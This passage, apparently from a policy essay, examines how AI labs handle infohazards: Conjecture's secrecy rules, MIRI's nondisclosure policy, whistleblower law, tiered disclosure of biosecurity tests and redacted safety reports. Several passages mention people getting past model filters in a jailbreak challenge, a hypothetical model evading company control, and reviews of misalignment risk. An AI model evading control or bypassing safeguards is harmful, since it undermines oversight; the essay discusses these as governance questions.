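The same commenter expected a busy coordinator to hold up research. A person with great power over a project who isn't in regular contact with it tends to slow it down, and months later the team realises that it could have finished earlier if it had consulted a colleague sooner. He suggested deadlines:

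- an answer on the same day, and ideally within three hours, when someone asks whether they may share a private project with a particular person
- two days for a request to add a collaborator to a secret project
- five working days for the coordinator's view on a change of disclosure level, with any agreed change under way within two weeks of the request

The published policy sets no deadlines for answering requests. A chief executive would find a short deadline hard to meet while travelling or raising money. A deputy with authority over routine requests could meet it but would also need to know the secrets, so answering quickly partly conflicts with keeping the group small.

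Giving the job to the chief executive also creates a conflict of interest, because the person responsible for the company's income and reputation would decide which findings stay hidden. A separate coordinator would have less reason to misuse the infohazard label, although a junior one might find it hard to refuse the chief executive.

### Mistakes and deliberate leaks

Conjecture's policy is to immediately fire anyone who intentionally breaks the rules, including senior leaders. People who break them by mistake should report it quickly so that the company can improve the rules, and Conjecture promised to be particularly lenient for the first few months. It also promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith, unless they had shared information in an especially egregious way.

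For example, suppose Ruth gets carried away in a conversation and mentions the rare words. She should tell the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard her. Asking those people to keep quiet would show them which part of a long conversation mattered, so if they were barely listening, it may be better to leave them alone. Conjecture expects to handle each case separately.

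The line between intentional and accidental breaches is less clear than the penalties suggest. An engineer who tells her husband about a project because she trusts him means no harm, but the policy appears to treat this as an intentional violation. Conjecture advises against confiding in a romantic partner, because every member of the project would then have to wonder whether everyone else's partner was trustworthy. Someone who needs to tell a partner can ask the team to let the partner in on the secret. But harsher penalties make people more tempted to describe a deliberate disclosure as a slip, or not to report it at all. A lab that wants to hear about leaks quickly might do better to reserve automatic dismissal for people who conceal them.

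Leahy, the coordinator, decides whether a leak was intentional. Conjecture admitted that this lets him decide alone, with his reputation as the safeguard. If he is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decides instead. In both cases, everyone who knows the secret can see how the decision was made. Conjecture added that it might bring in trusted outsiders.

The policy rightly covers the chief executive, who has the most secrets to leak and talks to investors, officials and rivals. But a close colleague who probably depends on him would judge his case, and outside review is optional. The colleagues who can watch the process also work for him. This leaves very little oversight when only three people know a secret. A firmer rule would require an outside reviewer whenever the suspect is the coordinator.

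Conjecture planned to discuss the policy with all its staff every quarter and to have project leaders check their access documents at the same time. Regular checks matter because people change teams, and the coordinator can't use an access document that is six months out of date to work out who might have leaked.

### The effect on staff

Most of Conjecture's employees were young and many were immigrants, so they socialized mainly with colleagues, who mostly talked about work. Someone on a secret project can't take part in much of that conversation. Conjecture treated this as a security problem as well as a welfare problem, because a stressed or lonely person is more likely to reveal the secret. It thought the risk was greater when the secret project was someone's main work, ran for a long time, or was particularly frightening.

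Conjecture considered several remedies. Managers could avoid giving anyone only secret work, or avoid separating collaborators who are used to telling each other everything. They could also let a trusted friend know the general nature of a project but not its technical details. Conjecture did not promise any of these, but it named two colleagues staff could confide in if they preferred not to approach senior managers.

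Conjecture also argued that the emotional difficulty of secrecy is appropriate, that relieving it might make things worse, and that the company should generally avoid employing people who find secrets hard to keep. It recognised that it couldn't fully act on this, because people are bad at predicting how they will cope. The two attitudes don't fit together well, because an employee who reads this has a reason to hide that she is struggling, and her managers need to know.

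A written policy can also make secrecy easier for staff. Without one, a person who declines to answer a colleague's question may seem rude or self-important, and has to work out how to handle each new secret. A junior engineer may know things that a senior engineer doesn't, and Conjecture wanted people to be able to keep secrets without social penalty and to gain no status from knowing them.

### Exceptions for people who report danger

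The rules so far depend on the people in charge wanting to prevent harm. If those people are careless or dishonest, the same rules help them hide their conduct, and the few people on an access document may be the only ones who could notice. Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat its infohazard policy. The published policy has no exception for telling a government body about a danger.

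*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He had refused to sign an exit agreement that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo had given Conjecture feedback on its infohazard policy two years earlier, which suggests that he didn't object to secrecy as such.

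A lab does not need non-disparagement agreements to contain infohazards. These agreements stop people from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts, which is very different from requiring them to keep a dangerous finding secret. Confidentiality terms are harder to judge, because a broad one can cover both a hazardous training method and evidence that managers ignored a warning.

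In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was not yet illegal. The signatories also doubted that companies could solve the problem by governing themselves. An analysis of an earlier bill for the California State Assembly quotes their view that the companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

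California responded in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars these developers from having any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents certain employees from reporting certain dangers. The wording is broad enough to include an infohazard policy.

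An employee can make a protected report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

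Suppose Ruth's employer is a frontier developer, her job includes managing such risks, and she has good evidence that a model can evade the company's control and cause a disaster on that scale. If the coordinator refuses to act, she can go to the Attorney General, and the access document can't lawfully stop her. She can also tell a colleague who isn't on the list, if that colleague is covered and has authority to investigate. SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist or another lab. This is a sensible compromise for infohazards, since the authorities can learn of a danger without the details becoming public. The section would do little for her if she were only worried that the rare-words method would speed up AI, because she could hardly show that this would lead to a specific disaster.

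Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide a way for covered employees to report dangers anonymously inside the company. Every month, they must update the employee who made the report, and every quarter they must inform officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Conjecture's procedure for judging its chief executive has no such independent route to a board.

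SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI cited an unrelated allegation of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, as is usual in such cases. Under the law, a covered employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

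The main weakness is how many people the law leaves out. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of the law, but only "covered employees" may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. Need-to-know rules make this worse, because an engineer on a secret project may be the only witness and still not be covered.

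Contractors have no protection under the section, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed contractors from the bill at a late stage, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the amended version. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that it found the narrower scope concerning. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for violating the protections, a trivial amount for a large developer, although an employee can also sue for damages. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a reported danger if nobody has broken a law.

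Few companies fell under SB 53 at first. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was above the revenue threshold. A research company of Conjecture's size could be far below the computing threshold and still have dangerous findings.

Congress had not filled these gaps by late 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A House draft described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on some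 state AI laws. By the end of November, its sponsors were rewriting it to preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No federal statute had overridden state AI laws by then. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Utah legislator who had withdrawn a bill to protect AI employees planned to reintroduce it.

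A lab can write an exception into its own agreements even if no such law covers it. The exception would need to name the authorities staff may report to, include contractors and former staff, and allow reports about a secret project without the coordinator's permission. The lab could still ask whoever reports to leave out technical details that the authority doesn't need. For instance, Ruth could report that managers had ignored a failed safety test without explaining how to train a model on fewer examples.

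## Deciding what to publish, when and in how much detail

A lab that has restricted a finding still has to decide whether outsiders should ever see it. It can publish unless someone gives a reason not to, or withhold unless someone gives a reason to publish. The two defaults would lead to the same decisions if reviewers had time to examine every result carefully. Reviewers usually don't have that time, so the default determines what happens to the results they don't examine.

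Suppose a lab produces 100 results a year, two of them dangerous, and can review 20 chosen at random. If it publishes by default, it releases the other 80 unreviewed, including 1.6 dangerous ones on average. If it withholds by default, it holds back the same 80, including about 78 harmless ones that others might have used. Withholding is therefore the better default only if one dangerous release does more damage than withholding roughly 50 harmless results. That could easily be true of weapons research and false of most other work. A lab can also publish by default after an embargo, as Google DeepMind reportedly does with some papers.

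### MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which it would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, explained the decision in a post written with his colleagues.

The policy suited MIRI's unusual research, which aimed to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and alignment so that people could "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gives the example of infinity, which neither he at ten nor the best mathematicians of 1700 could reason about coherently. By twenty he could, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI hoped to develop similar concepts for questions such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at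 a task. Its newest projects included a search for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

Soares favoured caution and possibly very long delays, partly because nobody could foresee how MIRI's results would be used. He thought they might resemble either of two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which shows the user how large the rounding error could be. It doesn't make any calculation faster, so discovering it would not speed up AI. If MIRI's results were like that, he thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify images either, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them might help capabilities researchers years later.

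Soares recognised that this argument depends on when AGI arrives. If existing methods were about to produce it, MIRI's ideas would have no time to influence capabilities, and secrecy would matter less. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about the timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

The same uncertainty makes MIRI's test for release hard to pass. A researcher who can't foresee the harmful uses of a basic insight probably can't foresee the helpful ones either, and so can rarely name the specific safety benefit that would justify publishing. A lab that applied the test strictly would release almost no basic research.

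MIRI also thought that its researchers did better work in private. Soares and others had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a tedious approval process, people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. As Soares described the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues first, and MIRI would need to check whether it was dangerous only before telling outsiders. Conjecture's need-to-know rule, by contrast, restricts what colleagues tell each other.

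The evidence for this benefit is weak. It consists of reports from people who knew what the closed rooms were for, and Soares did not compare what they produced there with what they produced elsewhere. But an earlier episode suggests that checking ideas for danger did take effort. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was safe before releasing it. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and it involved no practical engineering.

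The remaining reason was time. Soares compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on his discoveries about electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few lines of equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work, so Soares doubted they were getting much from the papers. He also thought researchers lose a surprising amount of attention to worrying about how their work will look, and compared MIRI to start-ups that work in secret to stay focused.

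Saving time would be a reason not to publish even if every result were harmless. This reason is also in some tension with the fear of helping capabilities research, because a result that hardly anyone can use is unlikely to be misused. The two reasons are compatible if they apply at different stages, since rough notes may be useless to everyone while a finished theory could be both useful and dangerous. In that case, MIRI's strongest reason for withholding its early work was saving time, and danger would become an important reason only once the work succeeded.

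Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that could have sped up their own work.
- MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside researchers.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
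- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and extra administration.

Soares expected the policy's drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to make up for some of the damage to recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing other researchers down, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the rest in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it had more money and saw outreach as less of its job. Soares also acknowledged that releasing a result late leaves others less time to build on it and makes duplicated work more likely.

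Of the five, the loss of feedback seems the most serious for this kind of research, because people who are confused about a subject have trouble noticing it on their own. Soares still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall, but by the end of 2020 MIRI had concluded that the new research directions had largely failed.

The policy covered most, but not all, of MIRI's research, and MIRI could share a finding with a chosen group, such as another safety team that kept its own work private. Soares also said he would share unfinished ideas with a project that was committed to the common good, took security seriously and had a strong interest in the same questions. MIRI later let one new researcher keep his whole programme public by default, because he thought his work depended on collaboration with other alignment and machine-learning researchers. He still intended to check each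 result for possible harm. A lab can therefore set a different default for each research programme, which seems more sensible than setting one for the whole organisation.

### Who has to approve a release

Soares did not specify who at MIRI would decide on a release, but Conjecture set a rule for its own projects. Before private information becomes public, every member of the project must agree, and the members must also get approval from "a strong majority" of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was considering the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth for this role, but had not confirmed any of them when it published the policy. For a joint project, both organisations must agree on at least one person whom they trust to decide. The policy describes no direct route from secret to public, so a secret project apparently has to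 become private first.

Outside advisers are useful because a project's members have an interest in publishing. Publication earns them credit, and after months of working in secret they may badly want to talk about the work. But the advisers have to learn the finding to judge it, which adds a few more people who could leak it. This risk matters mainly when they decide against publication, since an approved finding will soon be public anyway.

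The main objection to consulting outsiders is that it is slow. A commenter who worked at Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum where Conjecture posted its policy, predicted that it would take months when people expected days. Lightcone staff assume that every external party will be too slow and try not to depend on any. The commenter suggested getting the advisers to agree in advance to vote within a fixed time, such as one month. For internal decisions, the commenter proposed a single decision-maker and deadlines for the coordinator, which would also speed up a release.

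The size of the required majority also affects how often harmless results are blocked. Suppose Conjecture has four advisers, and each would independently approve a harmless result 80 percent of the time. Requiring all four to approve would block the result 59 percent of the time. Requiring only three would block it 18 percent of the time, and one unresponsive adviser couldn't hold it up alone. Conjecture didn't define a "strong majority", so its members can't tell which rule they have. The unanimous vote inside the project also lets a single member block a harmless result.

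Letting one person decide would be fastest, but this seems riskier for publication than for adding a colleague to a project, because publication is irreversible. A reasonable compromise would be to let one person decide after a month, provided that a minimum number of advisers have voted and most of them approve. Advisers who haven't answered should not count as approving.

### Releasing part of a finding

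A lab has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can announce a result without the method, describe the method without the data, show the details only to certain people, or delay publication until someone has fixed the problem the result reveals. Leaving out details works well for a data hazard, such as a list of laboratory steps, but does little to reduce an idea hazard.

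The most detailed public scheme for partial release covers tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of March 2025 divides the information from such tests into three tiers. The Forum developed the tiers in discussions with experts, and they reflect its member companies' early thinking. Under this scheme, information should go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

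| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | The research question, the field of biology, the general method, who took part, the limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Usually also the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and go-between organisations | Full descriptions of how an attack might happen, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and techniques used to get more out of the model |
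| 3. Private | Those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer, and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, details of the training data that improved its biology, and private datasets |

For example, suppose a company tests whether novices grow a harmless yeast more reliably with a chatbot's help. The public report would give the number of participants, how much biology they knew, how often each group succeeded, and an example task. Trusted researchers could also see the full study design and an explanation of what the result implies about more dangerous organisms. If a participant found a phrase that switched off the chatbot's safeguards, only the developer and others who needed to act on it would learn the phrase.

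How widely a company should share information can depend on what its tests find. Companies would normally name the model they tested, but should not if the test reveals an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risks. They can tell trusted networks that some model is vulnerable without saying which one or how. They can share the weakness more widely once the developer has repaired it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. Companies should mostly withhold full descriptions of the most severe threats, even from trusted networks.

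The experts disagreed about where some items belong. Many wanted companies to publish the techniques they use to get more out of a model, such as giving it extra tools, because other researchers can't reproduce a test without knowing them. Too few experts agreed, so the Frontier Model Forum put the details in the second tier, but suggested that companies might still publish the number of hours they spent or the general approach. Some experts argued that a company claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should reveal more than usual, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide if it is true.

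Adjusting disclosure to the results has two side effects. If companies normally name their models, leaving a name out hints that something is wrong. If companies describe reassuring results in detail and alarming ones in a sentence, the published research will make AI look safer than the full evidence would. A company could reduce both problems by deciding what to publish before it runs the test and explaining any later change to someone independent.

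The tiers also combine safety reasons with commercial ones. The third tier includes training data partly for "proprietary concerns", and the second includes proprietary test questions. The scheme is not binding, so a company that wants to withhold a result can usually find a category that justifies it.

### Full reports and public versions

Some companies write a full safety report for internal use and publish a version with parts removed. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it introduced its "AI Safety Level 3" protections against people using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The published *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) begins with a notice that the internal version has more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining.

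An outside researcher can still learn a good deal from the public version without learning how to defeat the filters. Anthropic had invited people to get past an earlier version of its filters with a method that worked on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four managed all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic printed one of the questions and the kinds of detail that earned points, but not the answers. It also admitted that the filters it planned to use in its products might be weaker than the ones in the test.

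Excluding preliminary analyses is harder to defend than the other two exclusions. Unfinished work can mislead readers, but in a fast-moving field almost any analysis may be refined later, so a company could use this reason to remove nearly anything inconvenient.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with a public version. Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum, but its reasons for making them include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general.

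Labs could cite intellectual property to withhold a large part of any technical report. Anthropic described a stricter standard in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. It removed commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit didn't justify revealing it, and other text where it expected publication to increase the risk of misuse. An internal team assigned to look for weaknesses could read the removed text.

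Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with very few redactions. Conjecture, by contrast, keeps its access lists short. If 200 people each independently had a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that none of them leaked it would be only 13 percent. Anthropic accepts this risk partly because any of these readers can object if the public version hides something important.

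Anthropic has to get an outside review of a report only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". A heavily redacted report on a less capable model needs no outside review, even if the model could help someone make a weapon. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can still request one.

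When a formal review takes place, Anthropic shows the reviewers everything except what it must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers must assess whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any affect their disagreements with the company. They have 30 days and can publish whatever they like apart from confidential information. This is a good way to judge redactions because the reviewers, unlike ordinary readers, can compare the public version with the fuller one.

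### What a redacted report can leave out

Leaving a subject out of both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report is harder for readers to detect than a redaction, which leaves a visible gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows why such omissions matter. It contains a section on the scope of redactions and a review of the company's risk assessment by one of its Claude models. The model had access to internal documents, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site. The model wrote that the report was mostly frank, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

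The report was otherwise revealing. The same article says that Anthropic's filters to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. An internal setting had disabled the filters and the records that would have exposed the problem. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use, but said the lapse made it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about. Its previous report, in February, had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. Reviewers couldn't have found that gap by reading the unredacted version of that report, because Anthropic hadn't noticed it either.

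In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had expected little from such reports and had been wrong, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it didn't have to. He found the August report moderately encouraging, assuming the company was not silently leaving out the worst. The missing incident makes this assumption harder to accept, although Anthropic did tell the public that something was missing.

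METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, also reviewed part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three of its staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The internal version of the report was their only source, so they could judge the redactions and the reasoning but could hardly discover what Anthropic had omitted from it. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments, the reviewers changed only minor wording and some points of method.

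The veto still makes the review less informative, because when a company can block reviews, the public sees only the ones it allowed and can't tell how many it blocked. METR expects different terms in future. A reviewer who could interview staff and search incident records would be much more likely to find omissions than one who receives only a finished document.

### What the law requires

Anthropic chose to publish its Risk Reports, but California's SB 53 makes some safety disclosures mandatory. Frontier developers above the law's revenue threshold must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of those risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses.

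A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, generally without redactions. They also publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

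Under the European arrangement, a regulator receives the full reports from the start. In California the company keeps the unredacted material, so an official who suspects a bad redaction has to request the original. Both systems accept trade secrets as a reason for redaction, so neither forces a developer to distinguish information that is commercially sensitive from information that would endanger the public. Neither requires anyone to publish individual research findings, such as a new training method.

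### Estimating whether to wait

A simple formula can help a lab compare the gains and losses from keeping a finding to itself. The value of withholding, compared with publishing now, is

(h − s)T − c

where h is the harm avoided in each month of secrecy, s is the safety benefit lost in each month, T is the number of months until others find the result, and c is the fixed cost of secrecy.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a lab discovers an inexpensive way to tell when a translation model is about to make a mistake. Other developers could use it to catch errors, but also to choose better training examples and build stronger models sooner. Scoring everything in points, the lab estimates that each month secrecy avoids 5 points of harm and loses 3 points of safety benefit. It counts moving the files and briefing the staff as a loss of 8 points.

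If others will find the method in six months, the value of withholding it is (5 − 3) × 6 − 8 = 4, so the lab should wait. If they will find it in three months, the value is (5 − 3) × 3 − 8 = −2, so the lab should publish. At four months, the value is zero. If the lab thinks three and six months are equally likely, it can use the average, 4.5 months, which gives a value of 1.

The answer is sensitive to small errors. At six months, raising s from 3 to 4 turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 2. A risk of leaks also lowers the result. If the secret has a 10 percent chance of leaking each month, and the lab gets no benefit from the month it leaks onward, the expected benefit falls from six months' worth to about 4.2 months' worth, and the gain from withholding falls to about 0.4.

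Partial release can be better than publishing everything or withholding everything. Suppose the lab publishes how to detect mistakes but withholds how to choose training examples. Each month, this still avoids 4 points of harm and loses only 1 point of safety benefit. After subtracting the same fixed 8 points, partial release is worth (4 − 1) × 3 − 8 = 1 point at three months, compared with −2 for withholding everything. At six months it is worth 10, compared with 4.

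The lab can measure c best, because it can count the hours spent on access lists and approvals, though c may also include losses that are harder to count, such as a discouraged employee or a missed collaboration. Nobody can measure the other three well. To know h, the lab would have to know what other people would have done with the finding. Christiano and his critics still disagreed about this for RLHF years after it became public. To know s, the lab would have to know which safety researchers would have read the paper and what they would have built on it. The value of t depends on unpublished work at rival labs, and the lab may not learn it even afterwards, because a rival that finds the same method may also keep it secret.

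People's interests can also bias their estimates of how soon others will make the same discovery. A researcher who wants to publish will tend to think that others are close, while a manager who wants to protect a product will tend to think that they are years away. The lab could ask several people to write down their estimates separately before discussing them, and publish only if that seems right across the plausible range of estimates.

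The formula does help explain why MIRI and a lab with many outside readers might reasonably choose different defaults. Soares thought that few outsiders could use MIRI's work, which makes s small, and that not writing it up saved time, which offsets part of c. On those estimates, even a modest h would justify not publishing. If hundreds of safety researchers use an interpretability team's papers, s is much larger, and the team would need a much stronger reason to withhold its work.

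The formula treats h and s as constant, but they can change suddenly. Once a developer repairs a flaw in its safeguards, hiding the flaw prevents almost no further harm, while other developers could still learn from it. The fixed cost of setting up restrictions matters only when a lab first decides whether to keep a result secret. After that, each further month of secrecy is worth h − s, however long others will take to find the result. A lab reviewing an old secret should therefore ask only whether secrecy still prevents more harm each month than it causes.

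## How a published policy is meant to build trust

A lab that decides not to publish a finding may still want to share it with one other lab. To do that safely, it has to predict how the other lab will handle the finding. Conjecture published its internal infohazard policy partly to make such predictions easier, and gave three reasons for publishing it.

Conjecture's first reason for publishing its policy was accountability. It thought that any organisation experimenting on large models should be extremely careful about speeding up AI, and it wanted outsiders to hold it to that ("shame on us if we break this principle"). The second was cooperation, because two organisations with similar rules don't have to work out what each may repeat, and to whom, every time they talk. The third was to invite criticism. Reviewers had disagreed about parts of the policy, and Conjecture said better versions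 were certainly possible and asked readers for them.

The third reason holds even if nobody trusts Conjecture, because readers can adopt a good rule from a lab whose conduct they doubt. The other two depend on readers believing that Conjecture follows its published policy.

### What another lab learns from the text

The simplest benefit is a shared vocabulary. Anyone who has read the policy knows what Conjecture means by a "secret" project. A request to "keep this between us" is much vaguer, because one person may take it to mean "don't publish this" and another "don't tell your manager". Shared labels prevent this kind of misunderstanding, but they don't stop people from being dishonest.

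The policy also makes Conjecture's handling of a secret more predictable. In a joint secret project, the infohazard coordinator of each organisation gets access. A researcher who confides in one Conjecture engineer should therefore expect the chief executive to find out, and she can decline to share anything if she objects. Conjecture itself thought that both sides had to show serious dedication to security, but it left its information security procedures out of the public version for security reasons. An outsider can therefore predict who would hear a secret but not how well the company would protect the files.

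Publishing an infohazard policy could also signal that a lab is serious about following it, though the signal is weak on its own. A signal is informative only if it burdens an insincere sender more than a sincere one. A warranty works because the maker of a bad product has to pay for the repairs. A lab that has no intention of following an infohazard policy can copy Conjecture's in an afternoon. The real burdens, such as slower research and isolated staff, come from obeying the rules, and outsiders mostly can't see them. The signal is a little stronger where a breach would be embarrassing. Conjecture promised to dismiss even senior leaders who leak deliberately, so if it kept such a person, it would look worse than a company that had promised nothing.

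The last mechanism is the loss of reputation after a leak. Conjecture said that anyone who leaked agreed-upon secrets would have their reputation "forever tarnished", and that mutual trust relied mostly on this at the current level of implementation. It thought this was enough for now because alignment was a small field.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe five conditions that make AI developers more likely to cooperate:

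- Each is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Each expects a lot from mutual cooperation.
- Each would lose little if it cooperated and the others didn't.
- Each would gain little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- Each expects a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

A published infohazard policy mainly affects the first. It hardly changes what a lab could gain by exploiting a rival's openness, because that gain depends on the finding and the market.

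### Whether reputation works for large companies

Reputation deters a lab from leaking or misusing a secret if the breach is likely to be discovered, people would blame the right lab, and that lab would lose more than it gained. These conditions are more likely to hold in a small field, where researchers know each other and need each other's help.

For example, suppose a lab could gain 10 points by misusing a secret, but would lose 20 points of future cooperation if others found out. If the chance of discovery is 80 percent, the expected loss is 16, so the lab does better by not misusing the secret. At 30 percent, the expected loss is 6, and a purely self-interested lab would misuse it.

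Large competing companies are probably closer to the second case. They have thousands of employees, many of whom later work for competitors, so an idea that turns up at another company could have got there in many ways. Their customers choose models mostly for quality and price, and few would leave because a company mishandled a rival's secret. A company with the best models is also hard to shun, and others may keep dealing with it after a breach because they need what it knows.

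However, only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so in one respect they are an even smaller group than the alignment field was in 2022. They expect to deal with each other for years, and a company that misused a warning about a jailbreak might not receive the next one. A researcher known for leaking would also have trouble finding another job, and employees may object if their employer breaks a safety agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites a statement on slowing frontier AI that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, which suggests that many of them care how their employers behave.

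Conjecture's claim therefore seems to hold for large companies with some findings but not others. Reputation may be enough to protect a report of a safeguard flaw, since the recipient gains little by misusing it. Reputation is unlikely to be enough to protect a much faster training method, because a single breach could be worth more to the recipient than years of cooperation.

A leak also harms labs that did nothing wrong. Conjecture called leaking a breach of trust in the alignment community as a whole, and one bad experience could make a lab wary of sharing with anyone. The lab that leaked suffers only part of this harm, so even in a small field, concern for reputation deters leaks less than it ideally would.

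### How many people the other lab can tell

A short calculation shows what a lab needs to know about a recipient before sharing. The numbers here are only an illustration.

Suppose sharing a finding gains B if the other lab keeps it secret and costs L if it leaks. If the chance of secrecy is q, the expected value of sharing is

qB − (1 − q)L

This is at least zero when q is at least L/(L + B). With B = 1 and L = 9, the lab should share only if q, the chance of secrecy, is at least 90 percent.

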